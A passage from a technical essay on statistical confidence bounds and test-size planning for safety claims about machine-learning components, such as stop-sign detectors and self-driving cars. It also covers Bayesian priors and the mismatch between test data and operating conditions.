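where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x, and φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. The correction is the same at x and −x. For a positive skewness and z above 1, it makes values below −z rarer than the normal curve predicts and values above z more common by the same amount. A two-sided method errs in both tails, so the two changes cancel. *Explicit non-asymptotic bounds for the distance to the first-order Edgeworth expansion* (2021) makes this point about hypothesis tests: skewness distorts the error rate of one-sided tests, and the distortion cancels in two-sided ones.

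The Wilson upper bound is too low when Z is below −z. Since this happens a little less often than the normal curve predicts, the bound is slightly cautious on average. A further problem makes the Wald bound less cautious. When chance produces unusually few failures, the observed rate and the estimated standard error are both too low, so the tester adds too small a margin to too small a rate. When there are unusually many failures, both are too high, but this doesn't make the upper bound too low.

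Liu and Kott (2009), in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, compared the one-sided coverage of ten methods for samples of 30 and every p from 0.001 to 0.999. They found that the Wald bound is systematically biased and that the Wilson bound has a smaller bias in the opposite direction. For upper bounds on rare failures, this means the Wald bound has too little coverage on average and the Wilson bound has slightly too much.

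Some methods correct for skewness directly. The simplest, which Peter Hall introduced in 1982, raises the Wald upper bound by (z²/3 + 1/6)(1 − 2p̂)/n. At 95% confidence and for rare failures, this is equivalent to adding about 1.07 failures to the count in n tests. The Wilson bound is about 1.35 failures above the Wald bound, and the exact bound about 1.57. The exact bound is therefore half a failure above Hall's bound, whose coverage is right on average. The extra half failure protects against the jumps between whole-number counts.

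Tony Cai, who co-wrote the 2001 review, extended the correction by one order. According to Thulin, Cai (2005) recommended the resulting bound for general use. Liu and Kott also rank it among the best for coverage close to the stated level, although its coverage can fall to 88% for samples of 30. With the formula they give, the bound is 0.98% after 5 misses in 1,000 images and 0.20% after none. The exact method would give 0.20% after no misses only at 87% confidence. Removing the average bias therefore doesn't make a bound safe after a test without failures.

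Two-sided coverage can hide an unreliable upper bound. Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021), in *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion*, reviewed 55 methods and counted errors on each side separately. They did so because a doctor who cites the upper end of a 95% interval to show that a treatment is safe expects to be wrong 2.5% of the time, but with an unbalanced method the risk can be anywhere from 0 to 5%. In their example, from a study of lung embolism, one of 225 low-risk patients had a complication. The upper end of the interval is 1.3% by the Wald method, 2.4% by the exact method and 2.5% by Wilson's. The published figure was 1.3%, probably from a resampling method with a bias similar to the Wald method's.

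### Small language-model benchmarks

Bowyer and colleagues tested the normal approximation on small benchmarks for language models. Many benchmarks of advanced skills have only tens or hundreds of questions because experts have to write and check each one. On a set of 20 tool-use questions, the approximation gave some models confidence intervals that extended beyond 100% accuracy and others intervals of zero width.

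To measure coverage, they simulated models with known accuracies. They drew 100 accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of answers at each of four test lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in all. They calculated intervals for each set at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and repeated the whole process five times with new random numbers. With 100 questions, the 95% interval from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. The intervals were also wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved. This agrees with Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), whose *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* showed that the normal-approximation (Wald) interval is longer than three alternatives unless the true proportion is near 0 or 1.

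For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. They consider the exact interval too wide.

The simulation suits its purpose but provides little information about rare failures. When accuracy is uniform between 0 and 1, only one model in twenty has a failure probability below 5%, or fewer than 5 expected failures in a test of 100 questions. The 92.5% figure is therefore an average over mostly easy cases. For a model that fails on 1% of questions, a test of 100 questions has no failures 37% of the time. The interval then has zero width and misses the true failure rate, so overall coverage is about 63%.

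Drawing the accuracies from a uniform distribution also favours the Bayesian interval, because its prior is that same distribution. When the two match, average coverage must equal the stated level. Bowyer and colleagues varied the distribution in an appendix. Still, a developer's models don't come from a uniform distribution, and a model proposed for a safety-related task should be very unlike a typical draw from one.

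A few hundred data points, the minimum in their title for using the central limit theorem, are therefore too few for safety claims. The Wald bound has the same 63% coverage with 1,000 images and p = 0.1% as with 100 questions and p = 1%, because both tests have one expected failure.

### The price of guaranteed coverage

The Wald bound is unsuitable for rare failures, so the choice is between the Wilson bound, which has about the right coverage, and the exact bound, which never has too little. Brown et al. and Bowyer et al. judge bounds by average coverage and prefer bounds like Wilson's. This makes sense when comparing many models on many benchmarks, because some intervals will have 94% coverage and others 97%, and no single interval matters much.

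An assessor of a stop-sign detector has one detector with one value of p, so if coverage is low at that value, good coverage at other values doesn't help. Gillibert and colleagues make a similar distinction. For most purposes they recommend the mid-P interval, a variant of the exact method that includes only half the probability of the observed count. This is the randomized bound with its random number fixed at ½, and it gives 0.99% for 5 misses in 1,000. But they advise the Clopper–Pearson interval for comparing a proportion with a value fixed in a protocol, or for work in a strongly regulated field such as clinical trials. The ceiling in a safety claim is fixed in advance, so their advice to use Clopper–Pearson applies.

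The exact two-sided interval needs more test cases to reach a given length because of the extra length of 1/n that Thulin found. Suppose that p is around 5% and the tester wants a 95% interval 5 percentage points long. The exact method, which guarantees coverage, needs 329 cases, about 13% more than the roughly 292 that would be enough without the extra 1/n.

For a one-sided bound, the exact method needs a similar number of extra images. If a test of 1,000 images has no failures, the Wilson bound is 0.27%, and the exact method needs 1,109 images without a failure to give the same bound. If the test has 5 failures, the exact method needs about 25 more images, all without a failure, to match the Wilson bound. Extra camera images are easy to collect. The Wilson bound is easier to justify when each case takes an hour of simulation or is a question that a specialist has to write, provided that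 the method is named in the report. When failures are rare, the coverage of a one-sided 95% Wilson bound is never much below 93%.

Sampling error is the only part of the uncertainty that the tester can calculate exactly, and the calculation takes one line of code. A difference of one or two percentage points in confidence may well be trivial next to the doubt about whether the test images resemble the road, but that doesn't justify using the approximation.

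### A rule in expected failures

A useful condition has to be stated in terms of np, the expected number of failures, because skewness and the jumps in coverage both depend on it. It should also be possible to check the condition before the test. Textbook conditions on np can't be checked then because p is unknown, but a safety claim that p is at most some ceiling supplies a value to use instead. If the claim is false, the chance of passing the test anyway is highest when p is barely above the ceiling. The tester can therefore use the ceiling times the number of test cases as the expected number of failures.

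For rare failures in a large test, binomial arithmetic gives these minimum coverages for one-sided bounds at a stated 95%:

| Expected failures | Wald: lowest coverage | Wilson: lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 83% | 94% |
| 10 or more | 87% | 94% |
| 50 or more | 92% | 95% |
| 100 or more | 93% | 95% |

At a nominal 95% confidence, the Wald bound is acceptable with about 100 or more expected failures if an actual confidence of 93% is enough, and the Wilson bound is acceptable with about 5 or more if 94% is enough. With fewer expected failures, or whenever the claim has to hold at the full stated level, the tester should use the exact bound. (For a component that fails most of the time, the same limits apply to the expected number of successes.) Gillibert and colleagues set a looser condition for the two-sided 95% Wald interval. They require more than 40 observed failures and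 more than 40 successes, and accept that the error on one side can then reach 3.75% instead of the intended 2.5%.

The normal approximation needs more expected failures at higher confidence levels, because the normal curve is least accurate far out in its tails. With 100 expected failures at the ceiling and a stated confidence of 99%, a component whose failure rate is exactly at the ceiling passes the Wald test about 1.75% of the time, against a permitted 1%. In the stop-sign test of Kläs and colleagues, with 200 expected misses at the ceiling and 99.99% confidence, the exact method allows 149 misses, the Wilson bound 147 and the Wald bound 153. Allowing four more misses than the exact method triples the chance that a detector exactly at the ceiling passes, from about 0.0001 to 0.0003.

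Few tests of good components come close to 100 expected failures. Reaching that number takes 10,000 images for a ceiling of 1% and 100,000 for a ceiling of 0.1%.

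## How many test cases does a given claim need?

The exact bound works for any number of failures, so a tester who uses it can plan a much smaller test than the normal approximation requires. Suppose a developer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the stop-sign detector misses at most 0.1% of signs. Call this ceiling p₀. The tester decides how many misses to allow, c, and looks for the smallest number of images n that satisfies

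P(K ≤ c) ≤ α when p = p₀.

In words, a detector exactly at the ceiling must have at most a 5% chance of passing. If the tester allows no misses, the condition becomes (1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p₀) = 2,994.2,

so the test needs 2,995 images. With one miss allowed it needs 4,742, and with two it needs 6,294. A short computer search finds these numbers. For a rough plan, the tester can divide 3.0, 4.7 or 6.3 by the ceiling.

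The number of images is inversely proportional to the ceiling, so a claim of 0.01% needs ten times as many. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number less, to 4,603, 6,636 and 8,403 images for the three tests. The tester has to fix both n and c beforehand.

### The risk of rejecting a good component

These numbers limit the risk of accepting a detector whose failure probability is above the ceiling. A test can also reject a detector whose failure probability is below the ceiling, and small tests often do. The table gives the chance of passing for two such detectors, one with half the permitted failure probability and one with a tenth.

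| Misses allowed | Images needed | Chance of passing if p = 0.05% | Chance of passing if p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | 19,439 | 82% | over 99.9% |

A detector whose failure probability is half the claimed ceiling fails the smallest test almost four times out of five. To have an 80% chance of passing, it needs a failure probability about 13 times lower than the ceiling. That factor falls to about 6 if the tester allows one miss and about 4 if the tester allows two. The smallest test therefore suits only a component whose developer believes it is far more reliable than claimed.

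Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, give an exact formula for the chance of passing, which they call availability. For a test of n cases, let c be the largest number of failures for which the exact bound is still at or below the ceiling. If the component's true failure probability is p, its availability is

P(K ≤ c) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to i = c. If even a test without failures is too small to support the claim, availability is zero. The ceiling determines the pass mark and the true failure probability determines how often the component meets it, so a developer who can guess p can calculate the chance of success before paying for the test. Priye and colleagues compared the formula with simulated tests in 432 settings and found an average difference of 0.00067.

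The formula explains why Kläs and colleagues used 100,000 images for their upper bound of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence. They could have supported the same claim with 4,601 images and no misses, but a detector with a true failure rate of 0.001 would have passed that test only 1% of the time. With 100,000 images and up to 149 misses allowed, the same detector is almost certain to pass, while one with a true rate of 0.0015 has only about an even chance.

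Adding images can make a good detector less likely to pass. Between 2,995 and 4,741 images, the test for the 0.1% claim allows no misses, so each extra image is another chance to fail. A detector with p = 0.05% passes 22% of the time with 2,995 images and 9% of the time with 4,741. A tester should therefore choose a number of images at which the number of allowed misses has just increased.

### The margin below the ceiling

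When a test allows many failures, the normal approximation gives a convenient planning formula:

n ≈ [z · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z′ · √(p(1 − p))]² / (p₀ − p)².

Here z is 1.645 for 95% confidence and z′ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing. The tester can then adjust the result with the exact formula. The number of cases grows with the inverse square of the margin between the true failure probability and the ceiling.

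Priye and colleagues work with components that act only when their confidence in an output is high enough and otherwise defer to a person. Suppose such a component may be wrong in at most 10% of the cases where it acts, and its true error rate is 5%. At 95% confidence, it needs 179 cases to have an 80% chance of passing, and it passes if it makes at most 11 errors. The planning formula gives 183 cases.

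A developer may want separate claims for 50 groups of inputs, with 95% confidence in all of them together. The Bonferroni correction then allows each claim a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and each group needs 450 cases if the true error rate is 5%. If the true rate is 9%, each group needs 13,407 cases, because the margin shrinks from five percentage points to one. The developer also has to specify whether the 80% chance of passing applies to each group or to all of them together. If each of 50 independent groups has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all pass is about 1 in 70,000.

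Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, also plan for both risks. They want a false claim to fail at least 80% of the time and a true one to pass 80% of the time. For a developer who claims a failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point, they call for 9,326 tests with at most 513 failures. But 513 is 5.5% of 9,326, the top of the claimed range, so a component with a failure rate slightly above that range would pass almost half the time. Allowing at most 493 failures would reduce this risk to the intended 20%, and a component with a failure rate of 5% would still pass about 90% of the time.

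### Sizewell B

The claim at Sizewell B, at most one failure per 1,000 demands at 99% confidence, requires 4,603 demands without a failure. The 5,000 simulated demands exceeded this by 397, which would not have been enough to allow for one failure. One failure in 5,000 demands would give a 99% upper bound of 0.133% and reduce confidence in the original claim to 96%.

A test that allows no failures carries a considerable risk of rejecting good software. A protection system that fails on one demand in 10,000, a tenth of the claimed failure rate, has only a 61% chance of getting through 5,000 demands without a failure. Engineers can accept this risk for software that they can correct after a failure, but the developer of a detector that will always miss some signs would do better to plan a test that allows some failures.

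Bishop and Povyakalo report another constraint on the tests at Sizewell B. The testers could get the hardware for only one component of the protection system, not for the complete system. Their paper shows how to combine failure-free tests of separate components into a bound for the whole. Consider three different programs that vote, where the system fails if at least two of them fail. The programs may fail on the same inputs, so multiplying their failure probabilities would be too optimistic. Bishop and Povyakalo assume the worst case, in which two programs always fail together, and arrive at

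u ≈ ln(1/α) / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tests for the two least-tested programs. For the Sizewell B claim, each program needs about 2,303 tests without a failure, or 6,909 in all. Testing the complete system would take 4,603.

### Pai's aviation example and Hoeffding's inequality

Machine-learning researchers often plan tests with a formula that needs no assumption about the failure rate. Pai uses it for a network that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. The network may miss a sign in at most 10% of images, but the braking system can still meet its safety target at a miss probability of 12.4%. Pai takes half of this gap, 1.2 percentage points, as the permitted difference between the observed and true miss rates, and allows a 0.1% chance that the actual difference is larger.

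Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of n independent scores between 0 and 1. For the observed failure rate p̂ and a tolerance ε it gives

P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to the permitted chance δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.012, this is 26,393 images.

The binomial distribution gives a much smaller number. If the true miss rate is 10%, about 6,800 images are enough to keep the observed rate within 0.012 of it with the same probability. Most of the difference comes from the variance. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every failure rate, including 50%, where a single score has its largest variance, 0.25. At 10% the variance is 0.09, which is 2.8 times smaller. The remaining factor of 1.4 arises because the exponential expression is well above the tail probability it bounds. Pai calls the result pessimistic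 and notes that the normal approximation could reduce it.

A safety claim needs only an upper bound, which reduces the number of images needed a little further. If the network misses 10% of the test images, about 6,500 images are enough to bring the exact 99.9% upper bound down to 11.2%. About 1,750 are enough to bring it down to 12.4%, the highest miss rate the braking system can tolerate. But a network whose true miss rate is exactly 10% would pass that smaller test only about half the time. Raising its chance of passing to 80% takes about 2,800 images, which is still only about a tenth of Pai's figure. All these numbers assume independent images.

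The gap is far larger for rare failures. Showing a failure probability of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence, from a test without failures, takes about 1.5 million cases with the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 2,995 with the exact method. The inequality is useful for graded scores, where an output can be partly right and the binomial distribution does not apply, but a tester has no reason to use it for outputs that either pass or fail.

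### Where testing becomes infeasible

Even with the exact method, some claims are out of reach. The same formula gives these amounts of failure-free testing at 95% confidence:

| Claim | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| One failure per 1,000 demands | 2,995 demands |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| One failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

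*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. On one test computer, the first failure would take an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to appear. On 10,000 computers, it would take 114 years. Demonstrating this failure rate at 95% confidence would take three times as long, even if no failures occurred.

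A required catastrophic failure rate of one per billion hours is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if one system on each aircraft fails at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many other systems.

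Whether a claim is feasible to test depends on how often the system receives an input as well as how rarely it may fail. A flight-control computer typically processes at least ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that at this rate, a failure probability of one in a billion per flight leaves about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for each input. If the system instead received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time to the first failure would be 16 days. Reactor protection is closer to this second case. It is rarely needed, so a modest failure probability per demand corresponds to a very long time between failures. A camera system that has to be right many times a second is much closer to flight control.

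Correcting faults as they appear improves a system less and less as testing continues, because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first. Later faults take longer to find, and correcting them helps less. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. This limits how much developers can shorten a test by extrapolating the improvement from earlier corrections. Extrapolation is less reliable still for learned components, because retraining can introduce new failures while removing old ones.

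Importance sampling tests failure-prone inputs more often than they occur in use, then corrects for this. It can measure some rare failures with fewer tests, but it doesn't help with inputs that nobody thought to include.

The best-known application to a system with learned components is a 2016 RAND Corporation study, in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) repeats and extends the analysis.

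A fleet that large will probably have some fatal accidents, even if it is safer than human drivers. If its true fatality rate is 20% lower than the human rate, the RAND method requires about 5 billion miles, in which the cars would cause about 43 deaths. The Wald bound falls to the human rate at that mileage, while the exact bound requires slightly more, about 5.1 billion miles. Because the number of deaths varies by chance, a company that wants an 80% chance of showing that its cars are safer than human drivers has to plan for about 13 billion miles.

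According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be almost 14 times the human rate after 20 million miles and still 2.7 times after 100 million. Showing parity with human drivers takes fewer miles for more common events. If a type of injury is 100 times as frequent as death, it takes a hundredth of the mileage. But a lower injury rate does not establish a lower death rate unless injuries and deaths have the same causes.

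### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculations so far use only the test results. An assessor usually knows more, such as how the developer built the system and how similar systems have performed. Bayes' rule can combine this knowledge with the test results, but the choice of prior matters most when failures are few, as the comparison of the uniform and Jeffreys priors showed.

Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few stated beliefs about p, because it uses the worst prior consistent with them. Zhao and colleagues use two. The assessor has confidence θ that p is at or below an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the claim. The assessor is also certain that p cannot be below some tiny value, because tyres and engines fail even in a car with perfect software.

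They prove that the worst prior puts all its probability on two values, one at or below the goal and one above it. For a test without failures, the first value is the goal itself and the second is the ceiling p₀, or just above it. A higher second value would make the test result less likely and so weaken the case against the car, and a lower one would satisfy the claim. The probability that the claim is true after n miles without a death is then at least

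θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p₀)ⁿ].

Solving for the number of miles gives approximately

n ≈ ln(required odds / initial odds) / (p₀ − ε).

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the claim is parity with human drivers and the goal is a death rate 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs odds of 19 to 1 to reach a final probability of 95%. The test only has to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million miles.

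The same formula applies to more modest claims. For a ceiling of one failure per 1,000 cases and a goal of one per 10,000, an initial confidence of 90% reduces the test from 2,995 cases to about 830.

Zhao and colleagues name several possible sources of initial confidence. A self-driving car can have a relatively simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that stops the car, and engineers can verify it with established methods. Simulation and formal verification of the neural networks may add confidence. To put a number on the initial confidence, Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems with similar verification later proved free of dangerous faults, then lowering the figure to be cautious.

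The method uses only these beliefs, which don't specify how probability is spread below the goal, so no amount of driving without a death can support a claim stricter than the goal. After one death, supporting a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. The difference arises because, under the worst prior after a death, a car that meets the goal almost never kills anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that the car does not meet it.

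Changing the system also reduces how much earlier testing counts toward the claim. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim, and the developer then releases a new version. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the new version still needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million.

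The main objection is that the prior also needs justification. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, call choosing a prior a major difficulty of the Bayesian approach. They and their colleagues developed the conservative version to reduce this difficulty, but they point out that machine learning undermines the established methods for verifying conventional software. A separate safety monitor doesn't solve this problem, because its effectiveness depends on which car it monitors.

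In the example, this objection applies to almost the entire saving. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs 273 million miles, practically the same as without a prior. One who starts with 95% needs no test, because that is already the required confidence. The 90% confidence is in a death rate so low that demonstrating it by driving would take 27 billion miles, so it has to come from other kinds of evidence. Such evidence is scarce for a car whose core functions come from training. The method does make the dependence on initial confidence visible, because a regulator can dispute one stated number instead of a whole curve and calculate how many more test miles a lower number would require.

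Bishop and colleagues also propose a smaller claim. A company could estimate the probability that its fleet will have no accident over a limited period, such as the next year. As a rough guide, a uniform prior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that n miles without an accident will be followed by another m miles without one. Ten million accident-free miles therefore give a 90% probability that about the next 1.1 million will also be accident-free. Bishop and colleagues use conservative priors instead, and express the result as a date by which the risk will reach an agreed limit. A growing fleet covers the permitted distance sooner, so the company can control its risk by adding cars only as fast as its record allows.

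## Why does the bound hold only if the test data represent operating conditions?

Every test size calculated so far assumes that the tester draws the inputs from the operational profile. This is the first condition for statistical testing in IEC 61508, and a violation cannot be detected from the calculation.

Take a stop-sign detector that misses 0.1% of signs by day and 2% at night. Only 5% of the test images show night scenes, because the people who collected them mostly drove during office hours. The cars that will use the detector meet 30% of their stop signs at night. The failure rate in the test is

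0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%,

and the failure rate on the road is

0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 2% = 0.67%.

A typical test of 100,000 images has 195 misses, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.22%, a third of the true failure probability. The arithmetic is correct, but the bound applies to a car that meets 5% of its stop signs at night, and these cars meet 30% of theirs at night.

Collecting more images from the same source does not help:

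| Images | Typical number of misses | 95% upper bound | Chance that the bound reaches 0.67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.63% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.29% | under one in a billion |
| 100,000 | 195 | 0.22% | under one in a billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1,950 | 0.20% | under one in a billion |

With 1,000 images, the margin for sampling error is so wide that the bound sometimes reaches the operating rate by chance. A larger test brings the bound closer to 0.195%, which makes the tester more certain of the wrong failure rate.

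In general, let T(x) be the probability of input x in the source of the test data and q the failure rate that the test estimates. Then

p − q = Σ F(x) · [Pr(x) − T(x)].

With two classes, this is the difference in night shares times the difference in miss rates, or 0.25 × 1.9 = 0.475 percentage points. A mismatch therefore matters only if it involves something that affects failures. For example, the share of red cars in the background can differ between the test data and operation, as long as the detector misses signs equally often with and without them.

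The formula also shows how accurately the tester has to know the profile. In the test of 100,000 images, the margin for sampling error is about 0.025 percentage points. To keep the error from the mismatch that small, the night share in the test has to be within 1.3 percentage points of that in operation. With a million images, it has to be within 0.4 percentage points.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives an example in which two competent testers disagree. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its vendor has promised a German customer 90% accuracy. One tester tests it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. The other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7% and the vendor has kept the promise. The second tester would still reject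 the classifier. The first tester would report an upper bound of 7.4% on the failure rate, although the true rate in Germany is 9.3%.

### How samples go wrong

In both examples, the test set has the right classes in the wrong proportions. This mismatch is the easiest to correct, because a tester who knows the true proportions can weight each class's results accordingly.

The test data can also miss a class altogether. For example, images collected between May and September contain no snow. If 1% of the stop signs in operation appear in snow, they can add anywhere from zero to one percentage point to the failure probability, and the test can't show how much. Snow alone could therefore contribute ten times the failure probability allowed by a claim of at most 0.1%.

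Inputs in the same class can look different in the test and in operation. Suppose the tester corrects the night share to 30%, but all the night images come from lit city streets. Half the signs that the cars meet at night stand on unlit roads, where the detector misses 6%. The miss rate at night is then 4% instead of 2%, and the failure probability is 1.27% instead of 0.67%. If class j has share v in the test and w in operation, and failure rates r in the test and s in operation, then

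p − q = Σ (wⱼ − vⱼ) · rⱼ + Σ wⱼ · (sⱼ − rⱼ).

The first sum is the error from wrong shares, and the second is the error from changed appearance. Correcting the shares removes only the first sum.

Finally, operating conditions change after the test. A company may expand to a city with longer winter nights, a road authority may introduce a new sign, or camera lenses may get scratched. Each change creates one of the other mismatches, even if the test set was representative when it was collected. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, list drift over time among the selective factors that can distort a sample, and warn that such factors can go unnoticed.

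### Random sampling and coverage

"Representative" has more than one meaning. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2021) starts from six usages that the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller identified in 1979. One is a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion. Another is coverage, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard nickname "Noah's Ark" and which requires every group to appear at least once, in any proportion. A third is the absence of selective forces, meaning that the procedure favours no members of the population over others. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also find machine-learning researchers using the word both for a proportionate match and for a kind of coverage.

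The confidence bound requires test data drawn at random from the operational profile, but the sample doesn't have to match the profile's proportions. If snow makes up 0.1% of operation, a random sample of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of containing none. The bound still has its stated confidence, because the binomial distribution allows for unusually easy samples. If the 1,000 images are drawn only from summer, snow has no chance of being included, and no confidence level allows for that, even if the two sets happen to contain the same images.

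In conventional software testing, a single failed test can reveal a fault that a programmer then corrects, so testers aim for coverage, which means trying every kind of input at least once. In combinatorial testing, they describe inputs by parameters such as light, weather and distance, and choose test cases so that every combination of values for any two parameters appears at least once. Stricter versions cover every combination of values for any three or four parameters.

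The failure rate on such a set depends on how the engineers divided the inputs into classes. Suppose they take the same number of images from each class. With two classes, day and night, the detector misses 1.05% of the signs. If they divide the daytime images into seven kinds of weather and leave night as one class, night makes up an eighth of the set and the miss rate falls to 0.34%, assuming the detector misses 0.1% of the signs in every kind of daytime weather. Both sets cover all their classes, and the operating rate of 0.67% lies between the two results.

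Wiesbrock and Großmann observed this problem with an object detector. They repeatedly drew combinatorial test sets of the same size, covering two, three or four parameters at a time. The test cases were spread almost evenly over the classes, regardless of the classes' real frequencies, and the results never reproduced the developer's quality figures. Wiesbrock reports that using even rough estimates of the real frequencies gave much better results.

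*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus et al., 2022) defends combinatorial coverage for two uses that don't require an estimate of the failure rate in operation. In experiments on images of handwritten digits, it shows that combinatorial coverage can select test sets that stress a model and training sets that make a model more robust.

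Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, search for inputs on which a component fails. They tried their method on a stop-sign recogniser and on a component that finds railway track in camera images. One of their tools suggests combinations of conditions that the test set lacks, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, and engineers then filter out suggestions that are too unlikely or too hard to photograph. New images count as good test data if adding them lowers the component's measured performance. A longer search therefore gives a higher failure rate on the final test set, even for the same detector and the same street scenes.

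A bound from hard cases is cautious only if the test set is harder than operation overall. If it is, a detector that misses 1% of the test signs should miss a smaller share in ordinary traffic. But the engineers made the set hard only in the ways they thought of, so a set full of fog and faded signs can still have too few night images.

### The worst-case difference

When the test data and operation differ, there is a limit to how far apart the two failure rates can be. It uses the total variation distance, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes informally as the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two distributions can assign to the same event. "The component fails" is one such event, so the difference between p and q cannot exceed this distance:

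p ≤ q + TV.

*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) credits this inequality to a 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues.

For a finite number of classes, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. In the day-and-night example, it is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25 if the images within each class have the same distribution in the test and in operation. With an upper bound of 0.22% on q, the tester can claim only that p is at most 25.22%. The actual difference between the failure rates is about a fiftieth of the limit.

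The limit is this loose because it has to hold even for a detector that misses every sign at night and none by day. *On the Theoretical Equivalence* calls the limit over-pessimistic because it assumes that errors can fall on any set of inputs. In the example, the test result already rules out the worst detector, which would have missed 5% of the test images.

Researchers have derived tighter limits by considering only the errors that a given family of models can make. However, *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) explains that these limits include a term for the lowest combined error that any single model in the family could achieve on both distributions. Estimating that term requires labelled data from operation, and a tester with enough of it could measure p directly.

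To claim a failure rate of at most 0.1%, the total variation distance has to be below 0.1%. The share of night images, and of every other kind of image, would have to match between the test data and operation to within a tenth of a percentage point. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* adds that the distance tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from finite samples.

### The second ImageNet test set

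ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for it by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, for pictures from a similar period, had paid online workers check the labels under the original instructions, and then selected 10,000 images.

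Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model scored 82.9% on the original images, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from 82.5% to 83.2%, but 72.2% on the new ones. Sampling error on 10,000 images is about one percentage point, so chance doesn't explain the drop. Years of tuning on the original test set probably don't explain it either, because the newer models could have been tuned more but lost less accuracy than the older ones.

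Much of the difference came from how the researchers chose among correctly labelled pictures. Each picture had a selection frequency, which is the share of workers who agreed that it showed the object named in the label. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates:

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
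| Match the frequencies in the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule alone moved accuracy by 14 points, about as much as accuracy varied across nearly all the convolutional networks tested. All three sets fit the description "correctly labelled Flickr photographs of these objects", so that description is too vague to define a failure probability or a bound on one.

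The first rule should have made the new set as hard as the old one, but it didn't. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found out why in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so some confusing pictures got high scores by luck. Such pictures were probably more common among the Flickr candidates than in ImageNet, whose creators had already filtered out most of them, so matching on the measured scores let too many into the new set.

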